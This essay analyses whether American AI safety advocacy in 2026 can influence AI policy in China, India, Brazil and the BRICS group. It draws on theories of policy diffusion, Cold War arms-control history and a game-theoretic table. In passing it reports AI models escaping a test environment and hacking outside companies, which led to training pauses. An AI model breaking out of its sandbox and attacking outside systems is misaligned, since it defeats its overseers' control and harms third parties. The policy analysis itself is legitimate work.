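# Can American AI safety advocacy shape policy in India, China, Brazil and other major AI economies?

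## What American advocates ask for, and how to recognise influence abroad

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments and companies to guard against large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or bioterrorism, or through loss of human control over the systems. Worry about these harms, called "AI safety concern" here, is distinct from worry about jobs, deepfakes or biased algorithms, which has its own campaigners and often its own laws. AI safety concern is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

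This concern reached the top of the American AI industry in 2026, and in September the heads of several leading companies said that development should slow down. A slowdown in one country achieves little if laboratories elsewhere carry on. American advocates therefore need cooperation from foreign governments, above all China's, but also those of India, Brazil, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the European Union, which build AI, use it on a large scale or write rules for it. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether these governments will listen. Some expect concern to spread from the United States. Others expect each state to follow its own interests, whatever Americans say. Still others think that an American campaign meets distrust abroad, or that the US government's own policy undercuts it.

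### Who the advocates are

US-led advocacy consists of campaigns, open letters, lobbying and public warnings by people and groups working mainly in the United States. It does not include the US government, which often disagreed with the advocates in 2026.

The 2026 campaign drew its credibility from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, who can speak about systems that outsiders have not seen. The campaign groups are older and include the Future of Life Institute, which specialises in open letters, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which is the most pessimistic of the three. Academics, above all the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, add scientific standing.

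The label "American" fits many of these people only loosely. Hinton is a Briton who made his career in Toronto, and Bengio is a Canadian in Montreal. Russell is British and teaches at Berkeley, while Demis Hassabis, also British, runs Google DeepMind from London. ControlAI lobbies from London, and PauseAI, which organises street protests, began in the Netherlands under a Dutch entrepreneur, Joep Meindertsma. So when a British member of parliament repeats a ControlAI argument, the idea may not have come from abroad, and a government that takes Bengio's advice need not think of it as American.

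### The campaign of 2026

Anthropic opened the year's campaign on 4 June. It was the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude, the company's AI model, had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. They warned that the trend could end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help.

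Anthropic then said it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. The campaign's first document therefore already raised the question of foreign participation. In it, Favaro and Clark listed what a credible pause needs: several well-resourced laboratories in several countries, the same conditions for all, a way for each to check the others, and prior agreement on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They judged this harder than nuclear arms control, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. They wrote that a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else.

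Pigman's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* noted that White House officials and industry rivals had long accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to hold back competitors. Yet the same week, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before release. By mid-July, three chief executives (Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) had each published a detailed and rather similar proposal for regulating frontier AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

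The statement "Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI, usually by agreement among companies or states. The signatories, all employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

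*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy of the list of signatories, shows 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. It includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Within a day or so the total had passed 1,200. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an estimate that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The signatories' rank mattered more than their number. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had also helped to shape the wording. A foreign official could fairly read the statement as the position of two large firms as well as a protest by their staff.

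Others found it far too mild. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by thezvi, complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" hid many signatories' fear that future systems could destroy humanity. The Future of Life Institute had already gone much further in October 2025, with a letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people had signed the letter, including five Nobel laureates.

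Over the summer, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Early in September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws, Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California, called for a more lasting measure. In a letter on the site of the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked all frontier laboratories to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. They wanted the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and independent third parties to verify it, according to a California Senate press release.

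On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic. According to Huamani (2026), he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI and said that neither was acting responsibly. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and his resignation post had drawn over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

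The company leaders followed that weekend. On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He proposed international cooperation and outside evaluators working inside each laboratory, and said that Anthropic would take its own steps without waiting for others. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with his concerns the same day, and Altman said he would put off OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that the leaders' proposals still depended on cooperation among the companies and to some extent on regulation. Washington was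 unwilling to regulate.

Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, and blamed "negative forces" for the alarm. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, told the companies to slow down if they wished and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". On 14 September Trump added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). On 25 September, when he was still calling for AI to stay "exactly where it is", Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, sounded different.

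Four days later he hosted a ceremony where leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to run internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, including their capacity for cyber, biological and chemical harm. An internal team is to check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to check them again. A committee of independent directors is to receive all the reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems they reveal.

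The accord creates no legal duty, though its text leaves open the possibility of future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility". Mascellino noted that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common safety standards.

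### The distinctive demands

Advocates in this campaign want four things: testing of frontier models before release by someone other than the developer, outside audits of the developer's controls, a public authority with power to block a dangerous model, and the capacity to pause. That capacity means the treaties, triggers and inspection methods that a joint slowdown would require. The Future of Life Institute's letter implies the power to block, since a prohibition needs someone to enforce it. Many AI rules contain none of the four. A law on deepfake labels or bias in hiring software may be a good law, but it does not show that American safety advocates had any influence.

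| Demand | Position in the United States after the accord | A foreign rule that would match | A near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Executive order of June: 30 days for a preliminary government review | A state body tests frontier models for dangerous abilities before the public can use them | Safety approval for one product, such as a medical device |
| Outside auditors | Voluntary, under the accord | Independent evaluators inspect a developer's controls and report on them | A developer's assessment of itself |
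| Power to block | Absent from the accord; export controls held back two Anthropic models for several weeks | A regulator can refuse or halt a release on grounds of large-scale harm | Orders to remove unlawful content |
| Capacity to pause | Absent from the accord | A state prepares triggers and verification for a joint slowdown | A general promise of "human control" |

Some of the advocates' demands, if adopted abroad, are better evidence of their influence than others. The administration adopted a form of pre-release review in June. It also came close to blocking models. Nolan described how Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and how officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A foreign ministry that starts reviewing models may therefore have copied the White House rather than listened to the advocates. Adopting a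 capacity to pause is better evidence of their influence, since the administration has opposed it and few governments would arrive at it alone. The strength of the demand also matters. The July signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown, Amodei called in September for slowing down now, and the Future of Life Institute wants prohibition.

### How policies travel

Policy diffusion occurs when the choices or ideas of actors in one country change a government's policy in another. The standard account is *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), in which Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett asked why so many states had adopted free markets and democracy in the same decades. They defined diffusion more narrowly, looking mainly at how governments respond to other governments' earlier policies. Advocates usually offer an argument, and sometimes a draft, rather than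 an existing policy, but the four mechanisms in the article still apply.

In coercion, a powerful state or lender attaches conditions to trade, aid, credit or technology, and a weaker government complies because refusing would leave it worse off. With AI, the obvious incentives are advanced chips and access to the best models. Private campaigners control neither, so they can use coercion only if they first persuade the US government or the companies.

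Under competition, a government changes policy because a rival's policy threatens its exports, investment or security. This can lead to looser rules as easily as stricter ones. Johnson made this kind of argument against a moratorium, saying that the United States must not regulate in haste because China would gain. Officials in Beijing or New Delhi might likewise see an American slowdown as a chance to catch up.

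Learning occurs when a government changes its beliefs because of evidence from elsewhere. Usually, it sees how a pension reform or a central bank performs in another country and updates its view of what works. Hardly any frontier AI rule has been in force long enough to provide that kind of evidence. In 2026, a foreign government can learn from Americans mostly about the danger, through test results and incident reports, and much less about whether a given remedy works.

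Emulation means copying a policy for the sake of standing. Governments adopt the policy because they see it as what a modern, responsible state does, and they don't look closely at its effects. They often see it that way because respected experts or admired peers endorse it. A government might found an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, mainly because its peers have one. Emulation often produces the form of a policy without the substance, such as an institute with a director and a website but no access to models.

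US-led advocacy acting alone can realistically influence other governments only through learning or emulation. A government that has learned something should be more likely to keep its policy when fashion changes than one that has emulated others.

### Four tests of influence

Governments rarely announce that a foreign campaign changed their minds, and some have reason to hide it, so outside observers have to infer influence. Four tests help them do this.

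Timing comes first because it is the easiest to check. If officials had settled a policy before the campaign began, the campaign did not cause it. The events of June to September 2026 cannot explain a bill from 2024, but earlier American advocacy, such as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, might have influenced it. A policy that came after a campaign may still have had other causes. Laws take months or years to draft, so a statute that appears three weeks after an open letter probably has an older origin.

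The second test is whether the policy includes testing before release, outside audits, power to block or capacity to pause, and aims them at frontier models. Borrowed definitions, thresholds or phrases are stronger evidence of influence than a shared theme. A mention of "safety" is not evidence of influence, because the word appears in almost every AI strategy.

Influence can also be traced through its carriers, the people who brought the idea in. They may be witnesses before a committee, scientists on an advisory panel, company lobbyists, or officials who trained abroad. A documented chain from an advocate to a drafter is the best evidence of influence. The absence of such a chain from the public record is weaker evidence against influence, especially in closed political systems. The carrier's nationality matters less than the source of the idea. For example, an Indian scientist who presents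 the July statement to a ministry is carrying American advocacy, but one who reached the same conclusion independently is not.

Rival causes are the hardest to rule out. The policy may have a domestic origin, such as a local scandal, an election or a quarrel between ministries. It may also reflect a common shock, an event that moves several countries at once without any of them influencing another. OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in on 21 July 2026 and the laboratory staff published their statement on 28 July, so any government that acted in August could have been responding to either or both. The test is whether it would have done the same thing after the incident without the campaign. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic raise the same problem. Nolan reported that the OpenAI researcher who writes as Roon had publicly wondered whether the pauses were a success for the July statement.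 But both companies paused after their own models had attacked outside systems, which is reason enough to stop.

The tests can give different results for the same rule, as in this invented case. Marenia has large banks but no frontier laboratory. In October 2026 its finance ministry bars developers from releasing a frontier model to Marenian banks until a state laboratory has tested the model's hacking ability. The rule passes on timing because it comes three months after the July statement, and on content because it requires testing before release. However, the ministry's papers show that bank supervisors wrote it in August, after thieves used an AI agent to empty accounts at a local bank, and adapted it from existing rules for payment software. No campaigner gave evidence or sent a draft, so the rule fails on carriers. The theft is also a sufficient rival cause.

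Now suppose that a parliamentary committee adds a clause requiring Marenia to halt large training runs on its territory whenever the United States and China do so under mutual inspection. Two signatories of the July statement had proposed such a clause in testimony to the committee the week before. The theft still explains the testing rule, but it cannot explain this clause. American advocacy therefore deserves credit for the clause, but the law's main purpose is domestic, so it would be wrong to classify the whole law as either a result of American influence or free of it.

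The White House Accord is a useful comparison because the advocates were closer to power there than they are likely to be in any foreign capital. It came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and he was one of its signatories, so both the timing and the people involved suggest that the campaign influenced it. The accord only partly matches what the advocates asked for. It includes outside auditors on voluntary terms, but not the power to block or the capacity to pause. Safety failures are also a strong alternative explanation for the accord. Mascellino connected its language on models that hack other systems with a run of incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, and Basu likewise described the pact as Washington's response to safety failures. The campaign probably helped to get auditors into the text, but it did not persuade the president to support a slowdown.

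## The view that concern spreads from the United States

People who expect American warnings to influence other countries point out that most of the leading laboratories are American, and that their staff know things about frontier models that a ministry in Delhi or Brasília cannot find out for itself. An engineer who has watched a model break into computer networks can describe what happened, which is stronger evidence than an outside critic's prediction that it could. These employees also seem to be speaking against their own interest, because limits on frontier AI would cost their companies money. Sceptics reply that rules can protect a market leader, which is the charge that rivals and White House officials made against Anthropic.

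American restraint would also weaken other governments' main reason for racing, the fear of falling behind. How much depends on what those governments want. Some may prefer that everyone slow down, and race only because they expect the others to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who catch the stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A binding American rule would be nearly enough to get such a government to slow down. Others may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by racing whatever the rest do. They would see an American slowdown as a chance to catch up, and would join it only if cheating were easy to detect and penalized. Nobody outside Beijing can be sure which description fits China's leaders, and much of the disagreement about this view is over that question.

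People who hold this view also point out that researchers in Beijing, Bengaluru and São Paulo read the same research papers as their colleagues in California, and that many of them studied there. A warning can therefore reach a minister through the minister's own advisers, without any American campaigner being involved. But the same research papers and newspapers also carry the message that AI brings wealth and power.

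### What the advocates count as success

The campaign documents of 2025 and 2026 contain several versions of this theory. In the July signatories' version, concern spreads from laboratory staff to Washington and then to other governments. In Anthropic's, it spreads directly from one developer to the next. The Future of Life Institute relies on scientific consensus and public support, neither of which has to begin in Washington.

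They also differ on what would count as success. The July signatories would succeed once the tools for pacing existed, even if nobody had used them, while the other two would need an actual slowdown or a ban. A new AI law in India or Brazil would satisfy none of them unless it brought the tools, a slowdown or a ban closer.

### The boomerang

Political scientists were studying how campaigns cross borders long before AI was an issue. The best-known model is the "boomerang", from Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). As E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes it, local activists turn to international campaign groups when their own government blocks a change they want. Those groups rally foreign governments or international institutions, which then put pressure on the activists' government. The name refers to the way the demand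 leaves the country and returns with more force.

Under the military junta that took power in 1976, Argentine human rights groups failed to get results from their own courts. They took their evidence to organisations such as Amnesty International, and the Carter administration cut military aid to Argentina.

The model depends on a domestic group that already wants the policy, enough freedom for that group to work with foreigners, an ally abroad with real leverage, and a government that cares about the pressure. China offers little of this, because independent groups cannot campaign openly against the state and few outsiders have leverage over it. India has many advocacy groups and independent courts, though its law on foreign contributions restricts the money those groups can take from abroad. Brazil has well-organised digital rights groups with access to Congress. But in both democracies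 such groups have worked mostly on privacy, surveillance and discrimination, so they have had little reason to ask Americans for help with loss of control over AI. The ally with the most leverage would normally be the US government, but in September 2026 its president rejected a slowdown outright.

American advocates are a blocked group, which suggests using the boomerang model in reverse. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that international organisations start when they meet an obstacle in international policy, and then take to local partners. AI advocacy looks much more like this than like the usual pattern, in which local people ask for help and the campaign can therefore claim to represent them. A group from Berkeley that recruits partners in Delhi has to earn that legitimacy.

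### The life cycle of a norm

Sikkink's other model explains how a standard of behaviour becomes normal among states. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the process into three stages. In the first, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade governments that something they regard as natural is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who helped found the Red Cross, had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and usually have to get the norm written into international rules.

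If they persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. Governments then follow their peers in adopting the norm because they want legitimacy, conformity or esteem. In the last stage the norm is so familiar that hardly anyone debates it.

Women's suffrage fits the pattern well. By 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention, twenty states had given women the vote, about a third of those then existing. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries acted without any such pressure. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. By May 1997, 60 states supported it, again about a third, and by December 124 had accepted the treaty.

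Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before a third of states have adopted a norm, which today would be about 64 members of the United Nations. They add that some states are "critical", either because the norm's purpose fails without them or because other states look up to them. French and British support for a ban on land mines mattered because both countries made them, while South Africa's mattered because of Nelson Mandela's standing.

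The United States and China are critical to pacing in the first sense, because a pause that left out either of the two leading AI powers would leave most of the danger in place. The norm against land mines, by contrast, spread even though the United States refused to sign the treaty, and each country that stopped laying mines saved lives regardless of what the United States did. India and Brazil are closer to South Africa's position. They could give a norm standing among developing countries but could not make a pause work. Testing before release is less demanding, since a single country can require it for models sold in its territory.

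The theory is less encouraging for American advocates at the present stage, before the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that at this stage little changes in a country without a substantial domestic movement. For American warnings to change policy in India or Brazil, campaigners there would therefore have to take them up as their own. China is very unlikely to produce such a movement, though it does have scientists whom officials trust. However, the leading power does not have to adopt a norm first. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain, even though some of the original campaigners were American and British.

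Clear, specific norms also spread more easily than complicated ones, and "test it before you sell it" is easier to grasp than "deliberately pace the frontier". Campaigns against bodily harm to innocent people spread well too, especially when few steps separate the cause from the harm. An AI agent emptying a hospital's bank account is a more direct harm than human extinction, which would follow from a training run only through many steps, several of which experts dispute.

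States that are insecure about their international standing tend to embrace new norms most eagerly. This might help concern about AI safety spread to India and Brazil, which both want recognition as major powers, if they see caution as a source of prestige, but they could equally see owning a frontier model that way.

When a government breaks a norm it accepts, it feels obliged to explain why, and the explanation is evidence that it accepts the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the American justification for keeping landmines in Korea. In his answer to the laboratory leaders, Trump did not plead for an exception to a rule he otherwise accepted. By this measure, the norm of pacing had not taken hold in Washington in September 2026.

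The model is more useful for describing past successes than for forecasting. Finnemore and Sikkink conceded that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and could not predict when they would. Many norms never tip. Several of the people who won the vote for women also campaigned against alcohol, but that campaign failed to reach a critical mass.

### Western and Soviet scientists in the Cold War

The closest precedent is a network of Western and Soviet scientists who tried to restrain the nuclear arms race. They influenced the Soviet Union, a closed, one-party state, on national security, where one would least expect it. They began meeting in 1957 at the Pugwash conferences. In 1981 the US National Academy of Sciences opened separate talks with a Soviet counterpart group, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today.

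Much of the argument was about whether a nuclear test ban could be verified. Nikita Khrushchev halted Soviet tests in 1958, President Eisenhower followed five months later, and a 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. Underground tests stayed legal because American critics feared cheating, claiming that the Soviets could muffle an explosion 300-fold in a deep cavern, and Moscow suspected that the inspections Washington demanded were a cover for spying.

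Seismology offered a way round this. At the frequencies normally used to study earthquakes, a distant earthquake can drown out a small explosion, but at higher frequencies the explosion stands out. In September 1979, a Norwegian array picked up a test in Kazakhstan at these higher frequencies, though its yield was only half a kiloton, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The example comes from *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), a first-hand account by two Americans and the former head of the Soviet space research institute.

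The network revived after President Reagan announced a space-based missile defence in 1983. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy, set up a committee of Soviet scientists to deal with their American colleagues. The committee wrote to American scientists to ask whether they still opposed missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists, founded by former Manhattan Project scientists, replied that they did, and the two sides then exchanged visits.

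That August the Soviet government stopped testing anti-satellite weapons and submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations. According to a 1989 article in Physics Today, talks between American and Soviet scientists helped persuade it to stop, and the draft drew heavily on a model treaty by two American physicists, Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried. Such borrowed text is some of the strongest evidence of influence in this history.

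Velikhov had accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser to him. Gorbachev took power the following March, and on 6 August 1985, forty years after Hiroshima, he unilaterally stopped Soviet nuclear tests. The Reagan administration declined to join, and its officials suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and didn't need more, and that they might be cheating in Kazakhstan. According to von Hippel's memoir, *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2021), Velikhov responded to these charges at a meeting in Copenhagen that October by proposing that a credible third party come and check.

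The third party was an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Council proposed seismic stations around both countries' test sites, run jointly with the Soviet Academy. Velikhov consulted colleagues and sought government approval over a weekend, then signed. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their instruments on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk site. Soviet seismologists reached Nevada two years later.

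The stations had their clearest political effect in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to suspend American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviets did the same. The Senate did not agree to a moratorium until 1992, and President George H. W. Bush signed one into law that October. The law also required the government to open talks on a complete ban. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It has not entered into force, but von Hippel and colleagues report that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998. This history gives AI advocates a reason to care about foreign governments even while Washington resists, because visible Chinese openness to inspection would weaken the American argument that a slowdown hands China the lead.

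In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to examine Soviet decisions on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Yeltsin. He concluded that such networks were at times crucial in moderating Soviet policy, because they gave a closed society information and ideas it lacked. Reviewing the book, Abrams (2001) found the case strong and stressed that Gorbachev's test moratorium had not come from creative thinking in the defence and foreign ministries.

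In an earlier article, *The paradox of state strength* (1995), Evangelista observed that as Soviet politics opened up after 1989, campaigners became freer to argue but less able to get their policies carried out. A centralised state offers few ways to influence policy, but an adviser who persuades the leader may need to persuade hardly anyone else. On this reasoning, a trusted scientist might have more influence in Beijing than in Delhi or Brasília, where a proposal has to survive ministries, parliament, courts and the press. Current dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists rest on a similar hope.

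### Whether the ideas needed Gorbachev

Critics of this history say the scientists succeeded only when a receptive leader held power. The record on testing supports them. The network had argued for a complete ban since the 1950s, yet underground tests continued through Leonid Brezhnev's eighteen years in office and stopped within five months of Gorbachev's arrival. The moratorium also came nine months before the agreement on seismic stations, so the stations cannot have caused it, though they may have made it easier to prolong. But the leader did not have to be a reformer. Brezhnev signed the treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, and the anti-satellite moratorium began under Yuri Andropov, a former head of the KGB. Both measures suited the Soviet Union, which feared an expensive race against American technology.

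In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) took the objection further, arguing that Soviet economic decline was much more severe than earlier studies had assumed and that many of the ideas credited with changing policy largely reflected that decline. The more clearly economic pressure points to one response, the less it matters which adviser proposes it. To separate the effect of economic decline from that of new ideas, they examined hard-line officials, who felt the economic pressure but had little contact with the new thinking or resisted it.

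Soviet decline can explain why Moscow wanted to retreat, but it explains much less well why the retreat took the form of a test moratorium with American seismologists in Kazakhstan. Someone had to have that proposal ready. Charles Archambeau, an American seismologist, had designed a monitoring system for a joint moratorium that Reagan had no interest in, and Cochran had independently worked out a similar one. Sagdeev's committee had already advised against copying Reagan's missile defence and in favour of much cheaper countermeasures. The Commonwealth Institute traced how the work of Lutz Unterseher, a West German defence researcher, reached Gorbachev's advisers, and judged that it probably shaped the details of one of Gorbachev's most consequential decisions.

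The most reasonable reading is that material pressure and a willing leader made policy change possible, and the scientists influenced what changed. Even this reading relies heavily on the accounts of participants, who have an interest in being seen as influential. Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than he had hoped, according to conversation notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

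For AI, this favours the July signatories' modest request to build the tools for pacing before anyone agrees to use them. It also shows that the tools may go unused for a long time. The test moratorium needed a willing leader in Moscow and then, seven years later, a majority in Washington. Physicists in the same network worked out how to estimate a country's past plutonium production from traces in its reactors' graphite. A US government laboratory confirmed that the method was accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it yet.

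### The ozone treaty

Supporters of international AI rules often cite a faster success, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. American science and policy led the way. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, working at a Californian university, published their warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in spray cans and refrigerators. The United States banned most CFC sprays four years later.

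Countries gave up little by agreeing, however, because industry could replace the product. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it supported international limits. Refrigerators would still work, and the companies that sold the old chemicals could sell the new ones. Even so, China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to a fund that would help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

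Some measures AI safety advocates want are inexpensive. Testing and outside audits may delay a release by weeks, and the customer still gets a model. But a government that gives up training more capable systems has no substitute to buy, and no one has proposed a fund large enough to compensate it.

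## The view that each country's own interests decide

People who think national interests decide policy believe that governments regulate what hurts or helps people at home, and heed a foreign warning only if it concerns a harm or benefit they already care about. They expect AI to follow the pattern of the ozone treaty, which China and India joined only after richer countries had agreed to help pay. A country with no frontier laboratory has almost nothing to slow down and much to gain from using AI in its hospitals, farms and offices. A country close behind the leader gives up the most by stopping, because it loses its chance to take the lead.

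Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta developed this kind of explanation for environmental treaties in *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994). They sorted countries by how badly pollution harmed them and how much cutting it would cost. They expected countries with severe harm and low costs to push for strict rules, and countries with little harm and high costs to slow the talks. An AI catastrophe could reach every country, so with AI, countries differ mostly in how much they would lose by showing restraint.

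### Three kinds of state

The table below applies this reasoning to frontier AI, using invented numbers for three states. The leader and the close follower train frontier models. The adopter uses AI but trains no frontier models. Each frontier programme creates a risk of catastrophe that falls equally on all three states. The leader's programme adds 6 points to each state's expected loss (the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage), and the follower's adds 5. The adopter also benefits from foreign frontier work, since it can buy access to the models or use open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

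| | Leader | Close follower | Adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from its own AI | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Expected loss from the risk its own AI creates | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Gain from other states' frontier AI | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Expected loss from the risk other states create | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Net effect of restraint at home only | −4 | −7 | −5 |
| Net effect of restraint by others only | +5 | +5 | +8 |
| Net effect if leader and follower both stop | +1 | −2 | +8 |

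The net effect of restraint is the loss a state avoids minus the gain it gives up. The follower avoids 5 points of risk by stopping but gives up 12 points of gain, so it ends up 7 points worse off. Each of the three states loses by holding back alone but would like the others to hold back.

The adopter, a country without frontier laboratories, wants a joint pause most. Such countries have an interest in AI safety because they bear the risk too. A government that followed its interests in the table would promote AI at home while backing international limits on the leader and the follower. The adopter gains so much from a joint pause that it could afford to pay the follower to join. In practice, that might mean Brazil compensating China, which is hard to imagine.

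The results depend heavily on how large a government thinks the danger is. If the adopter's officials put it at a quarter of the table's figures, they would expect to lose 2.75 points from foreign frontier programmes and gain 3, so they would want those programmes to continue. If the follower's officials put the danger a fifth above the table's figures, a joint pause would leave the follower slightly better off, although it would do better still by cheating. The follower would stop alone only if its officials put the danger at about two and a half times the table's figures.

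Foreign advocates may therefore have some influence even if interests decide policy. They might change how dangerous Indian officials believe AI is, though not what India gains from it, and a modest change in belief could be enough to shift policy if a verifiable joint agreement is already on offer. This flexibility also weakens the theory, because anyone can explain almost any policy afterward by assuming that the government saw the danger as large or small. The theory is informative only if it predicts what governments will ask for. It does predict that adopters will promote AI at home and seek limits on others.

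### What the BRICS governments asked for

A good place to look for that pattern is BRICS, a group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa that has since admitted several other countries, including Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. In the table's terms, China is a close follower, while most of the others are nearer to the adopter, including India, whose government has built its AI strategy around wide use.

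In July 2025, at a summit in Rio de Janeiro, the leaders of BRICS agreed on a statement on the global governance of AI. As the model predicts, they promoted AI at home, calling it a "milestone opportunity" for development and saying that every country has the right to develop it, use it and write its own rules for it. They asked for easier access to the technology and its "critical components", and for technical standards that would not shut out smaller companies and developing economies. They also encouraged open-source development, which suits adopters, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after finding it is dangerous.

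The leaders' statement has a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, under a heading that calls for a "prudent approach", but the leaders did not ask for limits on frontier developers. They wanted AGI research to be ethical and its deployment responsible, so that it would speed up growth, especially in developing countries. They said they feared that a few actors would control AGI, which would deepen inequality and create new kinds of dependence. The natural remedy is more developers in more countries, which is close to the opposite of pacing.

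Several other passages resemble American advocates' demands but have a different purpose. The leaders wanted independent audits to check for bias. They promised that humans would keep "ultimate authority and oversight" but proposed no way to stop a model that escapes human oversight. Their wish for AI systems designed to prevent misuse, such as fraud and computer attacks, does overlap with AI safety concerns. But they left both immediate and long-term risks to be handled in line with "national policies and security considerations".

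The foreign ministers of BRICS (2025) maintained this position in a joint media statement that September, reaffirming their commitment to carrying out the leaders' decisions on AI. When the ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026, they again stressed AI's value for growth and asked for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026).

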